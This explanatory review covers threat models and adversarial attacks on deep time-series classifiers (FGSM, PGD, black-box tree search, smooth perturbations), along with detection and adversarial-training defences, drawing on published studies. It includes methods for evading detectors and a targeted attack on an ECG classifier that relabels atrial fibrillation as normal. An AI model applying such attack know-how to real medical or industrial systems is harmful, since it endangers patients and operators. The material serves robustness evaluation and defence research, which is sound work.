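# Threat models for adversarial attacks on deep time-series classifiers: pointwise, frequency-domain and time-warping perturbations

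## What does a threat model specify for a time-series classifier?

A time series is a sequence of numerical readings in order of time, and a time-series classifier assigns a label to such a sequence. It might label electrocardiograms as healthy or diseased, or detect from the noise of an engine whether a part has failed. Deep neural networks do much of this classification, and, as with networks that classify images, an attacker can often make them err by deliberately altering the input slightly. The altered input is called an adversarial example. How well a network resists depends on which alterations the attacker may make, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model that specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

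### The series and the classifier

A time series is a table X of numbers with T rows, one per time step, and n columns, one per channel (a sensor, or one axis of a sensor). The BasicMotions dataset, one of 26 in *Benchmarking Multivariate Time Series Classification Algorithms* (2020), has series of 100 steps in six channels, so each input is 600 numbers. The classifier assigns each input to one of four classes.

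A deep classifier passes the table through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions to produce one probability per class, and predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights, θ, to lower a loss L(θ, X, y), a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the true label y. In the usual convolutional architectures, short filters slide along the time axis and respond to local shapes. Ismail Fawaz compared nine deep classifiers in *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification* (2020), including the fully convolutional network (FCN) and the residual network (ResNet), and added his own ensemble, InceptionTime. The ResNet attacked in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) has nine convolutional layers with filters eight, five and three steps long, then averages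 over time and turns the averages into probabilities.

Researchers take most of their test problems from two public archives. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes how the collection at the University of California, Riverside grew from 16 datasets in 2002 to 128, all single-channel. *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018) introduced a multichannel counterpart, developed jointly with the University of East Anglia. Some of the problems are tiny, such as BasicMotions, which has 40 test series, so one extra mistake changes the accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026) surveys newer collections, including the MONSTER repository of much larger problems.

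### Goal, knowledge and allowed changes

The division into goals, knowledge and capabilities is standard in the literature on adversarial examples, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of why each part matters. The goal can be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular label. For example, the UCR archive contains spectrograms of pure beef and of beef adulterated with heart, tripe, kidney or liver (the readings run along wavelength rather than time, but a classifier handles them the same way). A fraudster selling adulterated beef as pure needs a targeted attack that produces the label "pure", because it doesn't help if the network mistakes kidney for tripe.

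A threat model specifies how much the attacker knows about the classifier. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute with them. An attacker with query access can submit series and see the output, which may include probabilities or only the label. An attacker with neither has to work on a substitute model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that evaluations usually assume white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks. Robustness to an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness to attackers who know less, but not the reverse.

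The third element is the set of changed inputs that the attacker may submit. For an original series X this is the perturbation set S(X), and most papers define it through a distance D and a budget ε:

S(X) = { X′ : D(X, X′) ≤ ε }

An adversarial example is a member X′ of S(X) that the classifier labels wrongly although it labelled X correctly. Some papers don't require the label for X to be correct and count any change of prediction. If D is the largest change to a single reading (the ℓ∞ norm), then ε = 0.1 allows each of the 600 BasicMotions readings to change by up to 0.1. Other choices of D limit the change by frequency, or compare X and X′ after shifting and stretching them in time.

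A perturbation set can be based on the sources of variation in the data instead of a single distance. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a network at the particle-physics laboratory CERN that reads two radiation monitors. Changes in the particle beam move both monitors together, while electronic noise moves each separately. The perturbation at time t in channel c is therefore 0.10·u(t) + 0.02·v(t, c), where u and v lie between −1 and 1 and the units are the standard deviation of the channel. Each monitor can move by up to 0.12, but their movements can differ by at most 0.04. An attacker therefore can't push one monitor up and the other down by 0.12, which a plain ℓ∞ limit of 0.12 would permit.

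A robustness claim covers only the changes its threat model allows. Carlini and colleagues describe a defence claimed to withstand changes with an ℓ2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) of up to 1.5. An attacker who beats it with a change outside that limit has learned something useful about the defence but has not refuted the claim. For the same reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models. Two attackers with the same goal and full knowledge of the network can still differ completely in which series they may submit, and this is how pointwise, frequency-domain and time-warping attacks differ.

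### Searching the set

Even a small perturbation set holds far too many series to try one by one, so attackers use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, g(X). This gradient has the same shape as X, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding reading increases.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from the behaviour of a linear model. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of N readings and the weights have average size m. An attacker who may move each reading by ε does best to move every one of them in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the output by ε·m·N. With 600 readings, an ε of 0.01 and weights of average size 0.5, the output moves by 3, although no reading has moved by more than a hundredth. Deep networks are not linear, but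 Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that they are close enough for the same trick to work. The attacker computes the loss on X with its true label, propagates it back through the network to obtain g(X), keeps only the signs, and takes one step:

X′ = X + ε · sign(g(X))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single leap with many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. It runs as follows:

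1. Start from X, or better from a random point of S(X).
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result lies outside S(X), replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection, Π.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

In one line, for the ℓ∞ norm:

Xₖ₊₁ = Π( Xₖ + α · sign(g(Xₖ)) )

For an ℓ∞ limit, the projection moves any reading that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted interval. For an ℓ2 limit, it shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. A targeted attacker lowers the loss for the desired label instead of raising it for the true one. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used the similar basic iterative method, which differs from PGD mainly in its fixed starting point.

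FGSM is tied to the ℓ∞ norm, whereas PGD can search any set for which the attacker has a projection, as *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) makes explicit. Where a projection is awkward, a change of variables may work instead. Fink and colleagues let PGD search over u and v, which need only stay between −1 and 1, and add a layer in front of the network that always turns them into a perturbation of the required shape. Because PGD is a search method, a claim of robustness to PGD means little unless it specifies the set that was searched.

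### Training on attacks and measuring the result

Adversarial training is the defence that follows most directly. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of the average over (X, y) of [ max over X′ in S(X) of L(θ, X′, y) ]

For each batch of training series, the trainer runs PGD on every series against the current network, keeps the original labels, and updates the weights as usual on the attacked series. The trainer then attacks the next batch using the updated network. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier done the same with FGSM, giving equal weight to clean and attacked inputs.

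Keeping the original labels assumes that every series in S(X) belongs to the same class as X. If some do not, the procedure trains the network on false labels. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, raise this objection to norm-limited training on time series.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly both without an attack and under a stated attack and budget. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds, and authors often compute it only over inputs that the network labelled correctly before the attack. The image classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, has an accuracy of 87.3% without attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The attack therefore succeeds on about 48% of the inputs that the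 network initially labelled correctly.

For the same network and perturbation budget, accuracy is 56.1% under one FGSM step and 50.0% under seven PGD steps. The difference arises because stronger attacks find adversarial examples that weaker ones miss. Robust accuracy measured under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, or an "optimistic" estimate, as Fink and colleagues call it.

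A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial examples exist. The search may have stopped too early, or the defence may have made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the errors, which is called gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets overfitted to those examples and had no robustness to PGD. According to Carlini and colleagues, an evaluator should be suspicious if a larger budget lowers the attack's success rate, an unlimited budget fails to reach 100%, doubling the number of steps still finds new errors, or examples made on a different network do more damage than a direct white-box attack. The 2014 results of Goodfellow and colleagues show a mild case of the last symptom. Their adversarially trained digit classifier erred on 17.9% of FGSM examples made on itself and 19.6% of those made on the original, undefended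 network. Only a proof can show that no perturbation in the allowed set causes an error, and proofs are available for far fewer networks and sets than attacks are.

### Two kinds of transfer, and two kinds of test

"Transfer" has two meanings in this field. Adversarial examples transfer between models when a series made to fool one network also fools another. When Ismail Fawaz and colleagues made FGSM examples on a ResNet, the accuracy of an FCN on them fell by 38.2%. Robustness transfers between threat models when a network defended against one perturbation set also resists another. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against ℓ∞ changes, and it kept much of its accuracy under their ℓ2 attacks.

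A static evaluation tests a defended network on examples made against another model, while an adaptive evaluation makes the examples against the defended network itself, taking the defence into account. The CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy is 86.0% on seven-step PGD examples made on an undefended copy, but 50.0% on those made on itself. The static figure is only about a point below the accuracy on clean images, so anyone who saw it alone would think the problem nearly solved. Carlini and colleagues consider non-adaptive tests to be of very limited use, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that testing a fixed perturbation on a fixed defence cannot support a claim about an attacker who knows the defence.

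The two distinctions interact. Suppose a researcher trains a network against time warps and then tests it on pointwise examples made against an undefended network. The warp-trained network might score well because its robustness to warps extends to pointwise changes, or because the old examples don't transfer to it. The researcher can tell these explanations apart only by testing it on pointwise examples made against the warp-trained network itself.

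### Why the image limits came into question

Norm limits came to time series from image research, where a small change to every pixel leaves the picture looking the same. In a time series, the size of a change to the readings may not match the size of the change in meaning. Delaying a sine wave of height 1 that repeats every 50 steps by a single step changes some readings by 0.126, which already exceeds the ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used. Delaying a sharp spike by one step changes two readings by the spike's full height. Belkhouja and colleagues give the example of a signal whose frequency has been altered by the Doppler effect, which keeps a recognisable pattern but is far from the original in Euclidean (ℓ2) distance. They also report adversarial examples that were further from their originals in ℓ2 than series of two different classes were from each other. That counts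 against ℓ2 as a measure of similarity, though it does not show that any particular example had changed its true class. Some distortions of time can also change the meaning. A uniform delay preserves the gaps between heartbeats, but a local stretch alters them, and a diagnosis may depend on those gaps. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a well-defined minimum because a network that fails against norm-limited attacks will "almost certainly" fail against more realistic attackers. Passing this test does not show that a network can withstand other attacks.

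## What happens when every reading may change by a small amount?

A pointwise perturbation δ = X′ − X is a table of the changes added to each reading of the original series X. A norm measures its size, and the same perturbation can be small by one norm and large by another.

### Measuring a pointwise change

Let δᵢ be the change to reading i, where i runs over every time step and channel. The three usual perturbation sets are:

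- ℓ∞: the largest |δᵢ| is at most ε
- ℓ2: √(Σ δᵢ²) is at most ε
- ℓ0: at most k of the δᵢ differ from zero

Take a single-channel series of T = 100 steps. Moving every reading by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of √(100 × 0.01) = 1.0. Moving one reading by 1.0 and leaving the rest alone also gives an ℓ2 size of 1.0, but the ℓ∞ size is ten times larger. An ℓ2 budget of 1.0 therefore allows both changes, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows only the small change everywhere, and an ℓ0 budget of ten readings allows only the spike. In general, a perturbation that changes k readings satisfies

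‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √k · ‖δ‖∞

so nobody can convert one budget into another without knowing how many readings changed. The ℓ0 count also puts no limit on how far a reading moves, and attackers who use it normally add an ℓ∞ cap.

The same ℓ∞ budget also allows a larger total change on a longer series. A budget of 0.1 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.49 on a series of 24 readings and 2.7 on a series of 720. In the linear model behind FGSM, the attacker can move the output 30 times as far on the longer series if the average weight magnitude is the same.

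Nor does ε mean anything without the scale of the data. Many researchers z-normalise each series, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. An ε of 0.1 is then a tenth of a standard deviation, and the largest permitted perturbation has a tenth of the ℓ2 size of the series itself. On raw readings in volts or watts, the same 0.1 could be negligible or enormous. (Whether a deployed system normalises before or after the attacker acts also affects which perturbations are valid.)

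### The first tests across the archive

In 2019 Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked a ResNet on all 85 datasets then in the UCR archive. The only earlier attack on a time-series classifier that they knew of had fooled a nearest-neighbour method on one simulated dataset. Later work still uses their budget of ε = 0.1.

FGSM reduced the ResNet's accuracy by 43.2% on average, and the basic iterative method (BIM) reduced it by 56.89%. The paper gives no average accuracy before the attacks, so the average afterwards is unknown, but it reports accuracy before and after for two datasets. On Ham, where the task is to tell Spanish from French dry-cured ham, BIM reduced accuracy from 80% to 21%. On Coffee, where the task is to tell Arabica from Robusta beans, FGSM reduced it from 100% to 50%. Guessing between two balanced classes would give 50% accuracy, and the 21% on Ham means that BIM caused the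 model to misclassify most series.

Neither attack reduced accuracy on DiatomSizeReduction, where the network was right only 30% of the time before the attacks. The attacks did not use the test labels, so they moved each series away from whatever the network had predicted, which can correct a wrong prediction.

As expected from the arithmetic above, shorter series were harder to attack. ItalyPowerDemand, which has the shortest series in the archive at 24 readings, was the second-hardest dataset to attack, and both attacks needed a budget of about 0.3. Three of the six hardest datasets were simulated, and Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that their classes were designed to be easy to tell apart.

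They also varied the budget on FordA, a set of engine-noise recordings. As ε grew, BIM drove accuracy almost to zero, while FGSM stopped working. Carlini and colleagues list an attack that stops working as its budget grows as a warning sign. FGSM probably failed here because its single long step overshot the region where the gradient was useful.

The BIM examples also reduced the accuracy of a different network, the FCN, by 42.8%. This is about three quarters of the reduction they caused in the ResNet, whereas FGSM examples kept nearly nine tenths of their effect. However, this is a favourable case for transfer, because both networks were trained on the same series and use filters of the same lengths.

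### Attacking classifiers without gradients

Some time-series classifiers have no gradient at all. The classic one finds the training series nearest to the input, measured by DTW distance after the best alignment in time, and copies its label. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, attacked this classifier and an FCN on 42 UCR datasets of sensor and medical signals. Their work is also history by now, though the idea of a stand-in network remains in use. The attack has four steps:

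1. Submit half of the archive's test series to the target and record its answers.
2. Train a small convolutional network, the student, to reproduce them. This is called distillation.
3. Train a second network, the generator, to turn a series into one that the student assigns to a chosen class.
4. Give the generator's output to the original classifier and count the errors on series that it had labelled correctly.

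The student receives only labels in the black-box version and probabilities in the white-box version. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, Karim and colleagues compute these probabilities from the distance to the nearest training series of each class. The white-box attack on the FCN needs no student because the generator can train against the FCN directly.

The generator receives the series and its gradient, and its training loss has two parts. The first is β times the squared difference between the new series and the original. The second measures how far the classifier's probabilities for the new series are from a set of target probabilities. These are computed by setting the chosen class to 1.5 times the highest original probability, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. If the original probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the attacker chooses the third class, the targets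 are about 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. The other classes keep their original order, which leaves less to change. Once trained, the generator attacks a new series in a single pass.

The white-box attack on the FCN found by far the most adversarial examples. On FordA it found 796, compared with 103 for the black-box attack on the same network, and on one set of fetal heart recordings it found 915, compared with 28. The paper's text contradicts itself on how black-box attacks on the FCN compare with those on the nearest-neighbour classifier, but its tables show fewer successes against the FCN on most datasets. This doesn't mean the FCN is more robust, because the white-box attack found many errors that the black-box attack missed by relying on the student's gradients.

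These are counts, not success rates, so they are hard to compare between datasets of different sizes. They also depend on the target class. On the Trace dataset, three of the four attacks produced no examples when the target was class 1. When the target was class 2, those three produced 9, 3 and 1 examples, and the white-box attack on the FCN produced 37.

A bigger obstacle to comparison is that β penalises large changes without capping them. The mean squared change in the white-box FordA examples was 0.091, or a typical change of 0.30 per reading. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 would cap the mean squared change at 0.01. The results of Karim and colleagues therefore shouldn't be compared with those of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues as if both used the same threat model.

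### Changing only a few readings

An attacker may have to evade a detector as well as fool a classifier. One common detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress normal series and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar series badly, so the detector flags any series with a large reconstruction error. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2023) reports that a perturbation on UWave, a dataset of hand gestures, needed an ℓ2 size below 0.08 to escape such a detector. Imposing an ℓ2 constraint cut the attack's success rate from 48.7% to 18.5%.

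Ding and colleagues' BlackTreeS concentrates the change in a few readings by penalising the number changed (the ℓ0 count). A UWave series has 315 steps in three channels, or 945 readings. Spread evenly, an ℓ2 budget of 0.08 allows each reading to change by 0.0026. If the attacker changes only one reading in fifty, each can change by about 0.018, seven times as much. They claim a larger gain, from under 0.0001 to 0.005, but those figures match dividing the budget by the number of readings changed, which is correct for a limit on the sum of absolute changes but not for an ℓ2 limit. Concentrating the change still helps, but by a smaller factor than they claim.

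An attacker with only query access has to estimate the gradients from the prediction scores. Common black-box methods shift all the readings at once in a random pattern and measure how the score changes. Suppose the score is x₁·x₂ and the readings are (2, 5), so the true gradient is (5, 2). Shifting the first reading up and the second down by the same small amount gives an estimate of (3, −3), which has the wrong sign for the second reading. Shifting both up gives (7, 7). The average of the two estimates is the true gradient, but with hundreds of readings the attacker needs many random shifts before the errors cancel. Shifting one reading at a time avoids these errors but takes one query per reading, or 945 for a single gradient on UWave.

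BlackTreeS reduces that cost by searching for the positions that matter:

1. Divide the series into four regions, shift each region as a block, and score it by how much the output moves.
2. Keep the highest-scoring regions, up to 20, and divide each into four again.
3. Continue until the regions are single time steps.
4. Estimate the gradient separately at those steps and change the readings there.
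5. If the prediction is not yet the desired one, search again and add more positions, up to 100.

Block scores are rough at first and improve as the blocks shrink. On three UWave classifiers, they identified 81% to 88% of the 50 most influential positions, compared with about 75% for random shifts of the whole series and over 92% for single-reading estimates.

Ding and colleagues tested targeted attacks on five networks with a default ε of 0.3. On UWave, BlackTreeS succeeded on 57.5% of series on average, and the detector caught 14.3% of its examples. The best earlier black-box method, AutoZOOM, succeeded on 52.3%, and the detector caught 91.8%. BlackTreeS's average success was 70.3% on a climate dataset and 93.8% on one called Eye. When they chose the same number of positions at random instead of by tree search, success on UWave fell to 27.5% and detection rose to 49.8%, so the choice of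 positions, and not only their small number, helps the attack avoid detection.

The evidence for the gain in success is weaker than the evidence for the gain in stealth. UWave has 88 test series in this experiment, so the improvement on one recurrent network, from 19.3% to 27.3%, amounts to seven series. The PGD baseline was also weak. It had full knowledge of the networks but averaged only 41.6%, below two of the older black-box methods, so the low success rates on recurrent networks probably overstate their robustness. The stealth result comes from an existing detector that wasn't trained on sparse perturbations, so the experiment doesn't test a defence adapted to the attack. Changing 100 readings by 0.3 has an ℓ2 size of 3.0, far above the 0.08 that motivated the method, so the ℓ2 argument can't fully explain why the examples escaped detection.

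### Is the smallest change the best hidden?

A person looking at the plot may notice a change that an autoencoder misses. Making few changes, or small ones, does not guarantee that a series still looks normal. In *TSFool* (2024), Wang, Du and colleagues changed one pixel of a photograph and one reading of a heartbeat series, each by 37.72%. The altered pixel is hard to find, but the altered reading is an obvious spike.

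Their objection to minimising size goes further. The shortest way across a network's decision boundary may lead to a point that really does resemble the other class, in which case the new label is hardly a mistake. A slightly longer route may end deep inside the original class, where the error is glaring. To measure this they compare the attacked series with the average series of each class. Let a and b be the distances from X′ to the averages of the original class and the wrongly predicted class, and let r and s be the average distances of those classes' own members from their averages. The Camouflage Coefficient is

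C = (a / r) / (b / s)

If X′ lies 3 units from the average of its own class, where members typically lie 2 away, and 8 units from the average of the other class, where members typically lie 4 away, then C = (3/2) / (8/4) = 0.75. A value below 1 means the series is still closer to its original class, relative to each class's typical distance. Wang and colleagues consider an attack with a value above 1 at least a partial failure.

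TSFool aims for both a low C and a small perturbation, and uses no gradients. It targets recurrent networks, which process a series one step at a time and update an internal state. It first builds a simple automaton that imitates the network's state changes but groups inputs by their raw values. It then looks for series that the automaton classifies correctly but the network misclassifies, on the assumption that these look typical of their class. For each one, it takes the nearest correctly classified series of the same class, moves it towards the misclassified one until the prediction is about to flip, and adds a little random noise to push it over the boundary.

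The comparison on ten UCR datasets included nine other attacks, five of which appear here. Size is the perturbation as a share of the data's range.

| Attack | Success rate | Size | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.12% | 37.13% | 1.08 |
| PGD | 76.84% | 22.71% | 0.99 |
| C&W | 69.90% | 5.16% | 0.94 |
| HopSkipJump | 83.17% | 3.86% | 0.89 |
| Boundary Attack | 79.01% | 3.04% | 0.88 |
| TSFool | 87.76% | 4.63% | 0.81 |

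Boundary Attack made the smallest changes and TSFool had the lowest coefficient (C), so the two criteria rank different attacks first. But among the other five attacks in the table, C falls steadily as the perturbation shrinks, so minimising size already achieves much of the camouflage.

TSFool also chooses which series to attack, whereas the other methods attacked every test series. Series chosen because they resemble a typical member of their class start with an advantage on the coefficient C, but Wang and colleagues report that running the other attacks on the same series confirms the comparison was fair. They also report that studies with 65 volunteers support the coefficient as a measure of what people notice. TSFool needs a suitable misclassified series to start from, so it can't measure robust accuracy across a test set as PGD can. The coefficient corrects for the position of the classes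 but not for timing, because it relies on ordinary distances to an average series, and averaging flattens any pattern that occurs at different times in different members of the class.

### Newer classifiers and self-supervised encoders

More recent classifiers often start from a self-supervised encoder, a network that learns to summarise series without labels, for instance by matching two altered views of the same recording. A simpler classifier then assigns labels from the summaries. Kroll (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, attacked three such encoders on 128 z-normalised UCR datasets with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The encoders can be compared because the data, normalisation and budget were the same for all three, although each result comes from a single run. The table gives the average share of the original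 accuracy lost.

| Encoder | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Strongest transferred PGD | One perturbation for all series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series2Vec | 10.8% | 21.3% | 27.7% | 14.9% | 29.1% |
| TS-TCC | 12.0% | 8.6% | 20.1% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| TS2Vec | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.3% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

In the transferred attacks, Kroll made the examples on a separately trained model. For the last column, an evolutionary search queried the target to find one smoothed perturbation to add to every test series.

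Kroll concludes that TS2Vec is the most robust and credits its training, which compares summaries at several time scales, but the attack results give reason for caution. Against TS-TCC, the iterative BIM did less damage than a single FGSM step, and examples made on a separate model did slightly more than PGD run on TS-TCC itself. Both results are symptoms of gradient masking, which Kroll suspects in TS-TCC. TS2Vec shows milder symptoms, since PGD did no more damage than FGSM and the transferred examples were again the strongest. Even on Series2Vec, one perturbation shared by all series did more damage than PGD, which could tailor a perturbation of the same size to each series. PGD evidently missed errors it could have caused within its budget, so all three encoders may be less robust than the table indicates, and TS2Vec's lead might shrink under a better attack.

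TS2Vec's loss of 7% is not directly comparable with the 43.2% that the ResNet lost under FGSM in 2019, although both were measured at ε = 0.1. The 2019 paper does not state its normalisation, covers 85 datasets instead of 128, and uses a network without a separate classifier on top of an encoder. Results also vary widely between datasets, which the averages do not show. Under PGD, TS2Vec kept its accuracy of 0.95 on ItalyPowerDemand but fell from 0.75 to 0.43 on ChlorineConcentration, where the classes differ only subtly.

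In the preprint *ReLATE+*, Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025) trained 14 architectures on six multichannel UEA datasets and applied seven attacks, with ε = 0.1 for those that take a perturbation budget. Their system tries to recognise attacked data from its frequency content, then picks a model that has withstood similar attacks on similar data. It correctly recognised a fully attacked dataset in 40 of 42 combinations of dataset and attack. Both failures involved DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary rather than working within a fixed budget. On NATOPS, a dataset of hand signals used with aircraft, the detector flagged 15.6% of the DeepFool examples and 100% of the FGSM examples. Seven of the 40 successes were on BasicMotions, where the detector also flagged every clean series as an attack.

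## How can an added perturbation be made to resemble the signal?

FGSM and PGD can keep a perturbation within a tight size limit and still leave artifacts that look nothing like a heartbeat or a spectrum. Attackers have tried to hide these artifacts by smoothing the perturbation, preserving the statistics of the series, or penalizing how far values move along the time axis. Each approach allows a different set of perturbations.

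### Where the jagged trace comes from

FGSM moves each reading by +ε or −ε, so its perturbation is a square wave that jumps by 2ε wherever the gradient changes sign. Under PGD and BIM, a reading whose gradient keeps its sign moves to the edge of its interval and stays there, so much of the perturbation also ends up at two levels. The sign often flips between neighbouring readings because a filter that responds to a sudden rise gives one reading a positive weight and the previous one a negative weight. The resulting pattern is visible on the long, nearly flat stretches of a plotted heartbeat, whereas the texture of a photograph hides it.

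Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, measure roughness by the average squared second difference:

s(δ) = average over t of (δₜ₋₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₊₁)²

A perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 has a roughness of 0.16. A sine wave of height 0.1 that repeats every 50 steps has a roughness of about 0.0000012, more than 100,000 times less. Both use the same ℓ∞ budget, and their ℓ2 sizes differ only by a factor of 1.4, so an attacker constrained only by one of these norms has little reason to prefer the sine wave.

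### Averaging over neighbouring readings

In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), Han, Hu and colleagues attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a 2017 competition on single-lead heart recordings. The network classifies recordings of 9 to about 60 seconds as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms or noise, with 88% accuracy. *Nature Medicine* published the work as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020).

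The attacker chooses a series of numbers θ, one per time step, and adds a smoothed copy of it to the recording:

X′ = X + (1/5) · Σᵢ (θ ∗ Kᵢ)

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which replaces each value of θ with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights in each kernel Kᵢ follow a Gaussian curve. The five kernels span 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 time steps, with standard deviations from 1 to 10.

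The weights of each kernel are positive and sum to one, so if no value of θ exceeds ε in size, no reading changes by more than ε. The smooth set therefore lies inside the ℓ∞ set with the same budget, but it excludes large, rapid changes. With these five kernels, smoothing reduces a θ that alternates between +ε and −ε at every step to about 4% of its original size and leaves a constant θ unchanged.

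Smoothing a perturbation after running PGD would erase much of what fooled the network, so Han and colleagues include the averaging in the optimization. They run 20 ordinary PGD steps to get a starting θ, then take another 40 steps along the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, clipping θ to between −ε and ε. They set ε to 10, presumably in the raw units of the recordings, since ten standard deviations would obscure the heartbeat.

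The attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. For recordings of atrial fibrillation, the attackers tried to make the network output "normal", a mistake that could leave a patient's risk of stroke untreated.

Two clinicians, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, then compared 250 pairs of original and attacked recordings. On average, they judged that both recordings belonged to the same class in 246.5 of the pairs. They also tried to pick out the attacked recording in 100 pairs per method, and succeeded for 95% of the PGD examples and 62% of the smooth ones, where guessing would give 50%. The smooth examples would probably be harder to spot in practice, because a doctor reading a real trace has no original to compare it with. However, the attacker would need direct access to the recording (Medical Xpress, 2020).

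Han and colleagues found that the smooth examples could be varied and still fool the network. They took one example, added small random noise, smoothed the perturbation again and repeated this 1,000 times. The network misclassified all 1,000 variants. Adding noise could produce adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings on which the attack had succeeded. Joining the left half of one variant to the right half of another, at a point where the two curves crossed, also produced adversarial examples.

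Other evidence from heart recordings supports smoothness as a guide to what people notice. In a survey for *ECGadv* (2019), most respondents found perturbations made under a smoothness measure less noticeable than those made under ℓ2. The smoothness measure also won 59.67% of the votes against a measure that combined the two. Cardiologists gave all the attacked recordings the same labels as their originals, though the test used only 12 originals.

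A smooth perturbation does not necessarily resemble the signal. For images, *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) lets the perturbation follow the picture, so that it is smooth in flat areas but may be noisy in textured ones and sharp across edges. Gaussian averaging ignores the content of the series. It rules out slightly sharpening the tall spike in each heartbeat, where an observer might miss the change, but allows a low hump on the flat stretch before the spike. Doctors call a hump there a P wave, and its absence is one sign of atrial fibrillation. With a large enough budget, a perfectly smooth perturbation could therefore change the correct diagnosis.

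### Charging for jumps

Pialla and colleagues (2022), in *Smooth Perturbations for Time Series Adversarial Attacks*, discourage jaggedness with a penalty. Their Smooth Gradient Method, which they tested more fully in the 2023 article, uses gradient descent to find the δ that minimises

−μ · KL( f(X), f(X + δ) ) + α · ‖δ‖2 + λ · Σₜ |δₜ − δₜ₊₁|

The first term rewards changes in the network's output probabilities f, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). The second penalises the perturbation's size, and the third penalises jumps between neighbouring readings. All three weights are 1 by default. Setting λ to zero gives the plain Gradient Method.

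Over 100 readings, a perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 has a jump penalty of 19.8, whereas a hump that rises to 0.1 and falls back has a penalty of 0.2. The penalty therefore suppresses sawtooth patterns, but it still allows an occasional sudden jump because an abrupt rise of 0.1 adds exactly as much to the penalty as a gradual one. The method also has no fixed budget, so an attacker can still use a rough perturbation if its effect on the output outweighs the penalty.

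Pialla and colleagues attacked InceptionTime on all 128 UCR datasets. The smooth method succeeded about as often as BIM with a budget of 0.1, and on most datasets its perturbation had a smaller ℓ2 norm. The plain Gradient Method beat it on almost every dataset, so requiring smoothness makes the attack less effective. On two datasets they examined more closely, Beef and Car, raising λ steadily reduced the number of successes.

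A larger perturbation can be harder to see than a smaller one. Of the perturbations that Pialla and colleagues compared on one series from the Beef dataset, the smooth one was the largest in ℓ2 but the only one they couldn't see on the plot. The smallest came from C&W (Carlini and Wagner's search for the least ℓ2 change that produces a chosen label) and contained sawtooth patterns. This was the researchers' own impression of a single series, so the clinicians' judgements in the heart study are stronger evidence.

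Pialla and colleagues first tested a detector as a defence. For each dataset, they trained a small FCN to separate original series from attacked ones, in equal numbers. It was right 62.0% of the time for BIM and 54.5% for the smooth method, where guessing would give 50%. The smooth examples were harder to detect, as expected, but the detector was poor even at finding BIM's sawtooth, which clinicians spotted easily in PGD's examples. They suggest that a deeper detector would do better, so 54.5% is weak evidence that smooth examples can escape a determined defender.

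Their second defence is adversarial training. They doubled each training set by adding a smooth adversarial copy of every series. The attack's success then fell on 122 datasets, dropping to zero on 72 of them, and stayed the same on the other six.

The zeros are hard to interpret because the attack's weights are fixed, even though they look like evidence of a near-complete defence. If training pushes the decision boundary a little further away, the size and jump penalties may outweigh the reward for crossing it, which would keep the search close to the original series. An attacker could then lower α or λ, and lowering either one found more errors in the paper's experiments before the defence was applied. Pialla and colleagues don't report robust accuracy under a stated budget, which would settle whether the defence works.

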